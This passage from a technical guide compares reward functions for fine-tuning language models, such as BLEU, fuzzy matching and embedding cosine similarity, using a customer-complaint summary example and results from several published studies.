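A caseworker would be happy with the paraphrase and would tolerate the padded copy, but could do real damage with the near copy. Every score ranks the paraphrase last. The edit ratio and BLEU rank the harmful near copy first, while both recall scores rank the padded copy first and would do so no matter how long the padding grew. If the three outputs formed a GRPO group with BLEU as the reward, their advantages would be −1.35 for the paraphrase, 1.04 for the near copy and 0.31 for the padded copy. The update would therefore make the near copy more likely and the paraphrase less likely.

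A second label partly fixes this. Suppose another member of staff had summarised the complaint as "Dishwasher leaks. Two repairs failed. She wants money back." The paraphrase now shares a run of seven words with a label, and its BLEU rises from zero to 0.45. The near copy still scores 0.82, because adding a label can only add matches. Extra labels can therefore raise the score of a correct paraphrase, but they don't lower the score of an output that gets a fact wrong.

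Counting the words a summary shares with its label separates good summaries from bad ones quite well if the policy's bad summaries are mostly off the subject or missing half the facts. It won't separate them well if the policy already covers the right facts and sometimes gets one wrong.

### The measures in OpenAI's grader

Builders do not need to program these scores themselves. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the scoring tools in the company's testing and fine-tuning services, lists the following measures for its text-similarity grader:

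| Setting | What it compares |
|---|---|
| fuzzy_match | characters, using RapidFuzz |
| bleu | n-gram precision with a brevity penalty |
| gleu | Google's variant of BLEU, which takes the lower of n-gram precision and recall |
| meteor | single words, including word stems and synonyms, with a penalty for scattered matches |
| rouge_1 to rouge_5 | n-grams of one to five words |
| rouge_l | the longest common subsequence |
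| cosine | embeddings of the two texts |

The guide marks cosine as "Only available for evals", so developers could use it to test a model but not as a reward in training. All the other measures depend on shared characters or words, although METEOR gives some credit for rewording because it also matches synonyms.

The name "fuzzy match" covers several calculations. OpenAI's sample code for a custom grader calls a RapidFuzz function that combines several ratios with different weights. According to RapidFuzz, one ratio in the same family gives full marks whenever one text's words are a subset of the other's, so the padded copy would get the maximum score. Builders should therefore test any ready-made function on a padded copy of a label before they use it in training.

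OpenAI's tools also let developers combine graders, for example by averaging a fuzzy match on a person's name with an exact check of the email address. The retailer could similarly have the model fill in a separate yes-or-no field for whether the customer accepts another visit. If the reward is the average of BLEU and an exact check on that field, the near copy with a wrong "yes" gets 0.41 and the paraphrase gets 0.50. This corrects the order of those two outputs, but the padded copy gets 0.79, so the reward still favours copying.

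OpenAI is closing these services. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company made existing evals read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled the shutdown of its Evals platform, including its graders, for 30 November. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with it, and it will stop accepting them from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Nearly all of the measures will remain available in open-source packages, which a developer can call from a reward function.

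### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested BLEU on general chatbot requests. They used 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They left out ties, so a random choice would agree with the users half the time. The data had no labels, so they had other language models write some. They then counted the answer with the higher BLEU score as the metric's choice.

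They compared it with two *reward models*, which are language models trained on human preferences to score an output without a label, and with a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one label from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one label from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one label from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
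| BLEU, five labels | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, and the two figures still differ in the October 2025 version. The gap between BLEU and that model is therefore either 1.4 or 3.4 percentage points. With 889 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 1.4-point gap could easily be chance and a 3.4-point gap is borderline. A combination of a reward model and BLEU, using one label from Claude, agreed with users more often than either did alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

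Length explains a good part of the result. BLEU with five labels beats random choice by 24 points, but picking the longer answer beats random choice by 15. Gemini is one of the strongest models in the comparison, yet its labels worked worse than Claude's. This is probably because Gemini's labels were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the label sources, agreement fell as the difference in length between labels and answers grew, with a correlation of −0.78.

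Chang and colleagues suspect that long texts contain so many unmatched n-grams that the useful matches have little effect on the score. The brevity penalty would add to the problem. When a label is 4.5 times as long as an answer, the penalty multiplies the score by about 0.03. Making the answer 10% longer raises that multiplier to about 0.045, which increases the score by half before counting any change in matches. The retailer can largely avoid this by telling the model how long staff summaries usually are.

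A separate analysis sorted 18,219 requests by subject, each with one label from Claude. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code and did poorly in mathematics and reasoning. Equal answers such as "one half", "1/2" and "0.5" can have no words in common. This weakness matters less in mathematics, where builders can usually check the final answer instead.

Agreement on Chatbot Arena may overstate how well BLEU works during training. The two answers in each Arena comparison come from different models and often differ a lot in quality, and removing ties leaves out the closest cases. In GRPO, all the outputs in a group come from one policy and may be nearly equal in quality, so BLEU's ranking of them may be mostly noise.

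### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward. They started from three *base models*, which their developers had trained to continue text but not to follow instructions: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The Llama model followed instructions so badly that it first needed supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples.

The training data came from the same 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, each with one label. People wrote 45% of the labels and language models wrote the rest. The base model answered every prompt, and the researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They made one pass over these "hard" prompts with GRPO, sampling eight outputs per prompt, each at most 512 tokens long. Each update used four prompts, which made 1,250 updates.

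For comparison, they ran GRPO with the smaller reward model and with a random number between 0 and 1 as the reward. They also fine-tuned on the labels directly, once for a single pass and once for 1,250 updates. The table shows the average score, from 0 to 100, over four instruction-following benchmarks. It also includes the version of each model that its developer had trained to follow instructions.

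| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, the first fine-tuning only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

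The random reward is a useful control because earlier work had found that random rewards can improve the mathematics of some Qwen models, so a gain from GRPO does not by itself prove that the reward carried information. Here the random reward barely changed the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one. BLEU added about ten points to the larger model's score, so that model did learn something from the words its outputs shared with the labels. BLEU also came within 1.3 points of the reward model there, and it was up to 48 times faster to compute.

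For someone who already has labels, the more important comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, and it does not favour BLEU. On Llama, a single supervised pass beat BLEU by 33.2 to 32.2. On both Qwen models, BLEU beat the single pass but lost to supervised training with the same number of updates, by 45.8 to 44.6 on the larger model and 37.7 to 33.8 on the smaller one. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair. Even with equal numbers of updates, though, GRPO takes more compute because it also has to generate 40,000 outputs. On these benchmarks, the retailer would have no reason to pay for the extra compute. The experiment did not measure forgetting, which might have favoured GRPO.

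One language model, gpt-4.1-mini, scored the answers on all four benchmarks. If its scores favour one style, all four averages shift together, so agreement between the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks. Style did differ between the methods. Among the larger Qwen models, formatting such as headings and bold text appeared in 48% of answers after one pass of supervised training, 71% after training on BLEU and 91% after training on the reward model. The supervised model also wrote the longest and most repetitive answers.

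A factual check depended less on the judge's preferences. A program extracted claims from the larger Qwen models' answers and searched the web for support. On two of three question sets, the model trained on BLEU had the best combined score for accuracy and number of supported claims, at 89.0 against 87.0 for the model trained with the reward model on one set and 54.2 against 50.5 on the other. On the third, the two were practically equal. However, the supervised model in this check had trained for only one pass, and the program tests whether claims are true, not whether they answer the question.

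### Which prompts and labels helped

The choice of prompts made a large difference. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts each, the larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, which is slightly below its score before training. An example in the paper suggests why. When asked for newspaper headlines, the untrained model wrote about a table of fruit, with some code and a few characters of Korean. Any headline about the right subject would share more words with the label than that. BLEU may have mainly taught the models to attempt the task, which models with instruction training have already learned to do.

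The source of the labels mattered too, though less predictably. These runs all used 1,000 hard prompts.

| Labels | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original mixture of human and model labels | 45.3 |
| Five labels per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini's labels produced almost no improvement. They averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty probably applied to most of its outputs. Labels from the small Llama model worked nearly as well as Claude's. Using labels the policy could plausibly match seems to have mattered more than using the strongest available model to write them.

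How often a label source agreed with Chatbot Arena users was a poor guide to how well a model trained on it would perform. The correlation was 0.34, which Chang and colleagues call moderately strong, but it is based on only five sources and could easily be chance. Combining BLEU with a reward model had matched users' preferences more often than either did alone, yet the model trained on the combination averaged 43.9, below the 45.3 for BLEU. Testing a reward on existing outputs can rule out a bad one, but these results give little reason to rely on such a test to choose between two decent ones.

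### The human ratings

Because a model could learn to match n-grams without writing better answers, Chang and colleagues also had two people compare the outputs of the larger Qwen models. The raters saw 120 pairs in random order, without knowing which answer came from the model trained on BLEU and which from the one trained on the reward model. One rater judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%.

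Both figures count ties as successes for BLEU. The stricter rater preferred the reward model's answer in 57 pairs, and the other 63 were ties or wins for BLEU. If at least seven of those were ties, this rater preferred the reward model more often than BLEU. Ties were common, with at least one rater declining to pick a winner in 57 of the 120 pairs. The raters were co-authors of the paper, although they had not set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand. When both picked a winner, they agreed only moderately more often than chance. The ratings make a collapse in quality unlikely, but they cannot establish that the two models are equally good.

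Before the comparison, the researchers removed stock openings from the outputs. After training on BLEU, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%, although fewer than 1% of the labels contained the word. The models trained on the reward model often opened with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues doubt that "Certainly!" was reward gaming, since the word would seldom match a label, and suggest that GRPO amplified a habit from the models' original training. If so, a policy can acquire habits that its reward never favoured, and someone would have to read the outputs to notice them.

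### Why BLEU worked this time

Earlier attempts to train on BLEU were unstable and produced worse text. Chang and colleagues credit their better result to stronger base models, high-quality labels from language models, and better training algorithms. This is plausible, because most of a strong base model's outputs are already fluent and BLEU is only needed to rank them. But they did not test the three causes separately, and Claude's labels had only a small advantage over the small Llama model's, which is weak evidence that label quality mattered.

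The run was also short. A policy needs time to learn to exploit flaws in a reward, and 1,250 updates at a low learning rate may have been too few. The larger Qwen model scored 45.3 after 1,000 hard prompts and 44.6 after 5,000, so most of the benefit seems to have come early. Chang and colleagues say they did not explore training time. Their evidence therefore doesn't cover longer training on BLEU, and anyone who tries it will probably need another measure to decide when to stop.

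## Scoring outputs by embedding similarity

BLEU gave the good paraphrase of the dishwasher summary a score of zero because the paraphrase shared no run of three words with the label. Comparing embeddings can avoid this problem. An embedding model is trained to turn texts with related meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. "She wants money back" and "Customer wants refund" should therefore have similar embeddings, although they share only the word "wants". The reward for an output is the similarity between its embedding and the label's.

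### From text to cosine

An embedding model splits a text into tokens and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. Its layers then adjust each token's list according to the tokens around it, so "leaks" in a complaint about a dishwasher gets different numbers from "leaks" in an article about a minister. The model then combines the tokens' lists into one, often by averaging them. One of the rewards in Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses MPNet, an embedding model that returns 768 numbers for a text of any length.

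An embedding model learns which texts should get similar embeddings by training on pairs of texts that belong together. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their embedding model on Tibetan sentences and their Chinese translations. Each training step pulls the embeddings of a sentence and its translation together and pushes them away from the embeddings of other sentences in the same batch. Other developers use questions paired with their answers, or pairs of paraphrases.

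The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*. If a is the output's embedding and b is the label's,

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / ( √(Σᵢ aᵢ²) · √(Σᵢ bᵢ²) )

The cosine similarity of two embeddings ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the label's was (3, 4). An output at (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. An output at (6, 8) would have a cosine of exactly 1, because the formula divides by the length of each vector.

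Many programs scale every embedding to length 1 before comparing them. The squared distance between two embeddings a and b is then 2 − 2 · cos(a, b), so using the negative squared distance as the reward ranks outputs in the same order as using the cosine.

### What the cosine can miss

The way embeddings are trained suggests that they will be weak at detecting one-word changes in meaning. The other sentences in a training batch are mostly about other subjects, so a model can separate the dishwasher summary from one about a late sofa by subject alone. It seldom has to separate two summaries of the same complaint that differ in one word. Training therefore does little to move "refuses third visit" away from "accepts third visit", or "3 March" away from "8 March". Averaging over all the tokens dilutes the changed word further. The harmful near copy, which scored 0.82 on BLEU, may well get a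 cosine similarity close to 1.

The retailer can easily measure how badly a particular model fails here. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence and found that the scores rose with equivalence. The retailer could run a similar test with pairs that differ only in a "not", a date or a sum of money.

Embeddings can also give a correct answer a very low score. Lins and Xu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Alignment*, list examples from a question-answering dataset. One true-or-false question asks whether the lungs contain alveoli and air sacs, and the label is "true". The answer "TRUE" has a cosine of 1.00 with the label, but an answer that opens with "TRUE" and adds a correct sentence about what alveoli are has a cosine of 0.04. In the same list, a paragraph on the history of probation gets 0.08 as an answer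 to a request for the definition of "violation". When the label is a single word, an output can lose nearly all of its reward by including a helpful explanation. Labels and outputs should therefore have a similar length and form, as they did for BLEU.

A third weakness is that every embedding model accepts a limited number of tokens, and programs usually cut off the rest. The text beyond the limit has no effect on the cosine, but its tokens still receive the output's advantage. If the first part of an output scores well, training also reinforces whatever comes after the cut, including repetition and false statements. This doesn't matter for a 15-word case summary, but it would for a report of several pages.

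### Small gaps become large advantages

Summaries of one complaint all concern the same dishwasher and the same customer, so their cosine similarities with the label may differ by only a few hundredths. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) argues that GRPO also suits open-ended tasks, because it can learn from any numerical score. GRPO can learn from these scores, but it divides their differences by the group's standard deviation, which gives gaps this small the same weight as large ones.

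Four summaries with cosines of 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84 have a standard deviation of about 0.0112, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for the earlier rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Some of those small gaps will be noise. If a real improvement in a summary raises the cosine by 0.01, and the choice of wording shifts each score at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, the better of two summaries gets the lower score about 24% of the time. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of groups, but a consistent bias does not. For example, if the embedding model always scores terse summaries 0.005 higher, GRPO will apply that bias in every group, which can reshape the policy even though the difference is too small to notice in any single score.

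Multiplying every cosine by ten, or adding a constant to it, leaves the advantages unchanged. The scale does matter if the reward has other parts, as many rewards do. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) trains a model to write explanations, using the unweighted sum of four scores. One is an adjusted cosine with the label's explanation, and another gives 1 point for putting the output in the required tags. Suppose that in the group above, the summary with a cosine of 0.84 breaks the format rule and the other three earn the extra point. The totals are 1.81, 1.82, 1.83 and 0.84, and the advantages are 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 and −1.73. The three well-formed summaries receive almost the same advantage, so the cosine has almost no influence. Once the policy has learned the format, every output earns the point and only the cosines differ. Training therefore shifts from format to similarity, even though the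 reward function stays the same.

### Training directly on the cosine

In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, to test whether reinforcement learning on the cosine could replace supervised fine-tuning as the step that teaches a base model to follow instructions. They used three base models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion. They drew 100,000 requests with labels from each of two datasets, TULU and INFINITY. For every request, the policy wrote eight outputs of up to 4,096 tokens, and the reward was each output's cosine with the label. The KL penalty had a very small weight of 0.001.

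Wang and colleagues compared two embedding models. The small one has 33 million parameters and accepts 512 tokens, which they consider enough for most outputs. The large one has 8 billion parameters and accepts 32,000 tokens, so it never cuts an output off.

The main test was AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed baseline model. The table gives the win rate in percent, *length-controlled* to correct for the judge's bias towards long answers.

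| Base model and dataset | Supervised | Cosine, small embedder | Cosine, large embedder | Supervised, then cosine (small) | Supervised, then cosine (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TULU | 4.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 7B, TULU | 8.3 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen 32B, TULU | 14.1 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
| Llama 8B, INFINITY | 14.9 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 24.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen 7B, INFINITY | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 31.9 |
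| Qwen 32B, INFINITY | 37.1 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 46.5 |

The paper's abstract highlights the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on INFINITY, which scored 26.34% with the cosine reward, 21.01% with supervised training and 30.73% with the two in sequence. The full table is more mixed. With the small embedder, the cosine reward scored lower than supervised training in two of the six rows, and on Llama with INFINITY it scored lower with both embedders. The best-supported result in the paper is that supervised training followed by the cosine reward beat supervised training alone in every row. That sequence also suits the retailer, who should start with supervised fine-tuning anyway.

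Part of the advantage comes from the correction for length. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with TULU, training on the cosine with the small embedder raised the corrected win rate from 14.1% to 19.1%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 10.9% to 10.3%. The answers had become 27% shorter, so if the correction is right, they were better for their length, but the judge didn't prefer them before the correction. In the highlighted row, the uncorrected rates are 19.6% for supervised training, 22.6% for the cosine and 22.6% for both in sequence, so without the correction, combining the methods shows no gain over the cosine alone.

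Wang and colleagues also ran 18 standard benchmarks. The cosine with the small embedder beat supervised training on between 9 and 16 of them, depending on the model and dataset. It did worse on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. After training on TULU, the smaller Qwen model scored 65.2 with supervised training, 62.8 with the large embedder and 56.7 with the small one, which was the same as its score before any training. On MBPP, a second programming test, the small embedder beat supervised training in all six combinations of model and dataset, so the cosine is not always worse for code.

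A more serious loss is on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Llama scored 18.0 before training and 58.4 after supervised training on TULU. When trained on the cosine instead, it scored 20.6 with the small embedder and 13.7 with the large one. An answer of 190 words and one of 210 can have almost the same embedding, so the cosine barely rewards meeting such a requirement. However, training on the cosine raised both Qwen models' scores by 11 to 18 points. They started at 42 and 49, so they probably already wrote compliant answers often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

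Training on the cosine preserved more of what the models already knew than supervised training did. Supervised training on TULU lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.4 to 57.0, whereas the model trained on the cosine with the small embedder scored 65.0. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, though here the reward came from similarity to labels instead of a check for success. But Wang and colleagues used one learning rate for all their supervised runs, while they adjusted the rate for reinforcement learning to each model family. A lower rate might have preserved more knowledge in the supervised runs. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* raises the same objection to other studies.

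To guard against repetition, they penalised an output by −1 if it repeated a stretch of text longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the label. They report that training was stable without this rule and that they included it as a precaution. The precaution is sensible with the small embedder, because repetition after the 512th token does not affect the cosine.

The paper also gives two conflicting definitions of the reward. The introduction defines it on embeddings of the request and answer together, but the formula in the methods section embeds only the answer. Embedding only the answer is better for anyone repeating the experiment, because including the same request in both texts being compared would push all the cosines towards 1 and make the gaps between them even smaller.

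### Using the cosine only to rank

Lins and Xu keep the cosine's ranking of outputs and discard the size of the gaps. Their data come from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions with short labels and excerpts from web pages. For each of 100,000 questions, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote three answers of up to 32 tokens, and the small embedding model that Wang and colleagues also used gave each answer its cosine with the label. Three answers make three pairs, each with a better and a worse member. A reward model R then learned to score the better member higher, by minimising

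loss = −log σ( R(x, better) − R(x, worse) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If R scores both answers equally, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If R scores the better answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. A pair with cosines of 0.83 and 0.84 has the same target as a pair with 0.10 and 0.90, so noisy pairs get full weight here too. But one model has to fit all the pairs, so contradictory errors should partly average out.

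The reward model receives the question and the answer but not the label, so after this stage PPO could train the policy on unlabelled questions. The drawback is a second proxy, because the policy now maximises the reward model's prediction of which answers would be close to labels.

Lins and Xu compared the result with the untrained model and with supervised training on the same dataset. The scores run from 0 to 100. "Web text" means the model also received excerpts from web pages.

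| Test | Before training | Supervised | Trained on cosine ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO with web text, ROUGE-L | 24.7 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| MS MARCO with web text, BLEU | 21.6 | 35.0 | 29.7 |
| MS MARCO with web text, cosine | 52.0 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| TriviaQA with web text, exact match | 66.9 | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| TriviaQA without web text, exact match | 57.1 | 1.2 | 59.6 |
| TruthfulQA without web text, one right answer | 37.3 | 31.1 | 37.3 |
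| Fact and fairness checks without web text | 77.8 | 72.6 | 78.3 |

On the dataset used for training, supervised training did slightly better than reinforcement learning on every measure, including the cosine similarity used to produce the ranks. These results therefore give no reason to prefer reinforcement learning when the only goal is to produce outputs close to the labels.

On other datasets, supervised training made the model worse, while training on the cosine ranks mostly did not. Lins and Xu say that their method surpasses supervised training by up to 50 times, based on scores of 59.6% and 1.2% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The more useful comparison is with the untrained model, which the method beat by 2.5 points. Lins and Xu attribute the supervised model's collapse to overfitting. That model still answers 53% of the questions correctly when given web text, so it may also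 have stopped answering in the form the test expects. The method's clearest gain is with web text, from 66.9% to 77.4%, which suggests that the policy learned to take short answers from the text it was given. In the last two rows, the method barely changed the model.

For tasks where the model writes an answer, Lins and Xu report the highest score from five trials. This overstates the score a builder should expect from a single trial and makes differences of a point or two impossible to interpret. Lins and Xu also did not ask people to rate the answers. The MS MARCO scores all measure similarity to labels, so readers can't tell from them whether a longer and better answer lost marks as the answer about alveoli did.

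### Weighting the dimensions of the embedding

The cosine gives every direction in the embedding the same importance. A weighted squared distance does not:

r = −(a − b)ᵀ U (a − b)

This is the reward that Benechehab and colleagues derived by choosing the matrix U to make the labels likely under the trained policy, applied to embeddings. If all the weights are equal and the embeddings have length 1, the formula gives 2 · cos(a, b) − 2, which produces the same advantages under GRPO as the plain cosine. Unequal weights can change the ranking. If swapping "refuses" for "accepts" moves the embedding only slightly but always along the same direction, a large weight on that direction would penalise the near copy's error heavily.

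In the workshop paper *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning*, Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a weighted distance of this kind between the embeddings of labels and answers. On a reasoning task, training with the learned reward matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. This is the most favourable result for embeddings as a reward, since every other study here compares them with weaker alternatives.

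However, it covers only reasoning problems, for which a true reward exists. Answers to these problems are often short, and a wrong answer usually differs from the label as a whole. But two case summaries can agree on everything except whether the customer will accept an engineer. We don't yet know whether learned weights can separate such summaries. The retailer could test this with little effort by fitting weights to labels and corrupted copies of those labels.

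### Thresholds

A threshold pays nothing for similarity up to a minimum level τ and stretches the remaining range to run from 0 to 1. If s is the cosine,

r = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) otherwise

This can change the advantages, unlike multiplication by a constant. The table shows the four summaries with a threshold of 0.825 applied. Its last column shows each cosine raised to the fourth power, another common adjustment.

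| Cosine | Advantage from the plain cosine | With threshold 0.825 | With fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | −1.34 | −0.82 | −1.33 |
| 0.82 | −0.45 | −0.82 | −0.46 |
| 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.84 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 1.36 |

With the threshold, the two weakest summaries tie and most of the positive advantage goes to the best one. If the threshold were 0.80 instead, all four summaries would be above it and the advantages would be the same as for the plain cosine. If it were 0.84 or higher, all four would get zero and the group would produce no update. A threshold therefore stops GRPO from ranking outputs that are all poor, but GRPO still ranks outputs that all pass, even when the gaps between them are tiny.

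Zhang and colleagues used this formula to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples so that it could produce usable Tibetan. They then ran GRPO on the remaining data, about 90,000 examples for translation and 15,000 for headlines, with eight outputs per input. They set τ to the similarity the model had reached after fine-tuning, but don't report its value. If τ was close to the average similarity at that point, about half of the early outputs would have received no reward for similarity.

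The reward also gave 1 point for staying in one language, because the embedding model handles both languages and might otherwise score mixed text highly. The total reward was 1.5 times the similarity reward plus this point.

The comparison below is with supervised training on all the same data. The last row is a reading test in Chinese, which the model already knew well.

| Measure | Translation, supervised | Translation, GRPO | Headlines, supervised | Headlines, GRPO |
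|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (translation) or ROUGE-L (headlines) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosine with the label | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Share of comparisons won | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Chinese reading test | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

As in Lins and Xu's experiment, supervised training brought outputs closer to the labels than GRPO did, even by the measure used as GRPO's reward. But Zhang and colleagues used fewer passes and a lower learning rate for GRPO (one pass at 0.0000005) than for supervised training (three passes at 0.00002). Longer training with GRPO might have closed the gap, but the model might also have forgotten more.

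GPT-5.2, the judge, preferred the supervised model's translations but the GRPO model's headlines. This may be because the tasks differ in how many outputs are acceptable. A translation has to convey everything in one particular sentence, whereas many headlines suit the same article, so imitating the reference headline is less useful. Case summaries are somewhere in between. The reliability of the judge's verdicts depends on how well it understands Tibetan, and no Tibetan speakers checked them.

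The benefit for older abilities was clear in translation and small for headlines. On the Chinese passages from the reading test, the average loss per token rose by 0.24 after GRPO and by 0.64 after supervised training. The average KL divergence from the starting model on those passages was nearly identical, at 0.041 for GRPO and 0.040 for supervised training, so it does not explain GRPO's advantage. Zhang and colleagues point to the extreme cases, where supervised training moved the probabilities further.

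They also varied the translation reward and measured the resulting cosine with the label. The full reward reached 0.72, replacing the embedding with BLEU gave 0.64, and using both gave 0.62. This comparison favours the embedding reward because the test uses the same measure as the training. Removing the language rule, a simple check on the script, had a larger effect than switching between the two similarity scores. Without the rule, the reward combining BLEU and the embedding gave 0.23, and the model often mixed Tibetan with Chinese.

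### Powers of the cosine

Raising the cosine to a power also favours the best outputs. Under GRPO this has little effect when the scores are close together, as the last column of the earlier table shows, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short range. The effect is larger when the scores are far apart. For example, raising cosines of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to the fourth power gives 0.002, 0.026, 0.130 and 0.410, which changes the advantages from −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 to −0.86, −0.72, −0.07 and 1.65. The second-best output is then no longer reinforced, because its advantage is slightly negative.

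Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, raised cosine similarity to the fourth power and trained with PPO. PPO does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so the power does widen small gaps. Cosines of 0.81 and 0.84 become 0.43 and 0.50, and the difference grows from 0.03 to 0.07. Plashchinsky also set negative cosines to zero before taking the power, because an even power would make them positive.

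Plashchinsky trained two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with 124 million and 774 million parameters. There were five small tasks: naming the mixture of two colours, giving a word's opposite, naming a category, copying a sentence, and rewriting a happy sentence as a sad one. A stronger model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the labels. Each run had 100,000 outputs. For comparison, Plashchinsky repeated every run with a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise.

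The reward of 0 or 1 stayed near zero in all five tasks, as the analysis of exact matching predicts. The embedding rewards rose to 0.7–0.8 for opposites, 0.35–0.5 for categories, and 0.6–0.8 for copying.

Those figures are the training reward itself, and Plashchinsky presents the results only as curves of reward, entropy and KL divergence. They show that PPO can raise the fourth power of a cosine, but not whether the answers are correct. An average of 0.75 could mean that three quarters of the answers match the label and the rest score 0, or that every answer has a cosine of about 0.93 and is slightly wrong. The distinction is important for opposites because people use "hot" and "cold" in the same contexts, and embeddings can place them close together. Plashchinsky already had programs that checked for correct outputs to compute the reward of 0 or 1. Running them on the models trained with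 embeddings would have shown how many answers were correct.

For sad sentences, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while the entropy fell almost to zero, so the policy had settled on a narrow set of rewrites. This is a concern because, as Plashchinsky acknowledges, generic or templated answers can score well without meeting the task's requirements.

### Subtracting similarity to generic text

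A summary such as "Customer is unhappy with a recent purchase" fits nearly every complaint the retailer receives. It will have a moderate cosine with nearly every label, which makes it a safe choice for a policy that is unsure of the details. Gudiño-Rosero uses a reward that makes such text less attractive:

r = 2 · [ cos(a, b) − cos(a, g) ]

Here g is the average embedding of many labels, so it represents a typical text of the right kind. Suppose the vague summary has a cosine of 0.60 with the dishwasher label and 0.80 with g, which gives it a reward of −0.40. A specific summary with cosines of 0.80 and 0.65 gets a reward of 0.30. The plain cosine with the label also ranks the specific summary higher, but the gap is 0.20, compared with 0.70 under this reward.

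Gudiño-Rosero's task was to write a statement of the consensus among several people's opinions on a policy question, even when one opinion contained an instruction meant to manipulate the model. The label was the statement a model had written from the same opinions without the attack, and g was the average over 3,000 such statements. They all discuss public policy in the same measured tone, so their plain cosines would be high whatever the group had decided. Training used an algorithm closely related to GRPO, with six outputs per input. The reward also included 1 point for the right format and 1 point for agreeing with the majority. The factor of 2 brings the similarity term roughly into the range from 0 to 1, and it has an effect only because the similarity term is added to these other points.

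The majority point directly checks the most important fact, which similarity might miss: a statement could have a high cosine similarity and still be on the wrong side of the question. The retailer's equivalent is the yes-or-no field for whether the customer accepts another visit. Because training used the sum of all three parts, a good result does not by itself show that the subtraction helped.

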